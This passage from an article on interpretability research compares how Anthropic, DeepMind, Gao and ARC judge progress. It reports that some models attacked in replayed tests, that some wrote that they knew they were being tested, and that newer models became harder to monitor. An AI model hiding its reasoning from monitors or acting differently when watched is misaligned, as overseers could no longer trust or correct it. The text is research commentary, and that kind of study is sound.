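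The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often wrote that they were in a test. Anthropic got the same ambiguous result with Sonnet 4.5. Even a perfect reading of a replay shows what a model tends to do in similar circumstances but can't prove what led to the original action, especially if the model acts differently from one run to the next.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

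Anthropic had been the best-known group pursuing the ambitious programme. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey added that over the past year it had moved substantially toward work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

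One of Lindsey's reasons is that, in investigations like those above, developers need to explain misbehaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect later models. He also expects written reasoning to become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had also become harder to monitor. Lindsey concludes that developers urgently need monitors that read activations.

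His reasons concern the growing need for interpretability and would apply even if the older programme were going well, whereas Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind concluded partly from slow progress that full reverse-engineering was too far off to be the main goal. The change is therefore weak evidence that full understanding is impossible, though a team that expected to achieve it soon would presumably have been slower to change direction.

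The team will continue basic research into how models think and how they generalise from training, alongside monitoring and finding the causes of misbehaviour. It now also looks for ways to characterise a model's thinking that don't start from a list of all its components, so it could learn a good deal about a model without coming any closer to a complete decomposition.

### What each side would count as failure

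The positions imply different tests of failure, on very different timescales. Only DeepMind's team states its time limit as a rule. The other entries follow from each group's stated goals.

| Position | What would count as failure | By when |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's team | An insight doesn't help on any meaningful proxy task, or a new method does no better than a simple one | About two weeks for an exploratory project, with one extension |
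| Gao | Explanations stop improving as the tests become stricter | No date; a sympathetic commenter suggests judging projects by what ten years of work could achieve, perhaps with help from AI |
| Anthropic's interpretability team | The work doesn't help anyone catch, explain or prevent misbehaviour | 6 to 18 months, or between June 2027 and June 2028 |
| ARC | Nobody can find explanations of trained networks that match the accuracy of sampling | Paul Christiano sees a significant chance of learning this between February and August 2027 |

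The short deadlines keep researchers from wasting years, but two weeks without a useful result is weak evidence about whether a network has a complete explanation. Gao's programme has no deadline, so researchers never have to treat slow progress as evidence against it, and a success in ten years may come too late for the systems people are worried about.

The Sonnet audit shows the disagreement most clearly. By the DeepMind team's standard, it succeeded once it repaired the test. Gao could accept the result and still object that nobody knows exactly why the steering worked, so nobody can say when it will stop working. Developers can test whether it still works by repeating the experiment on each new generation of models, with the same random-direction check. If simple steering keeps working, or fails in ways that other checks catch, the case for waiting for a deeper account gets weaker. If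 it stops working while the test results still look good, Gao will have been right that it is dangerous to rely on a fix nobody understands.
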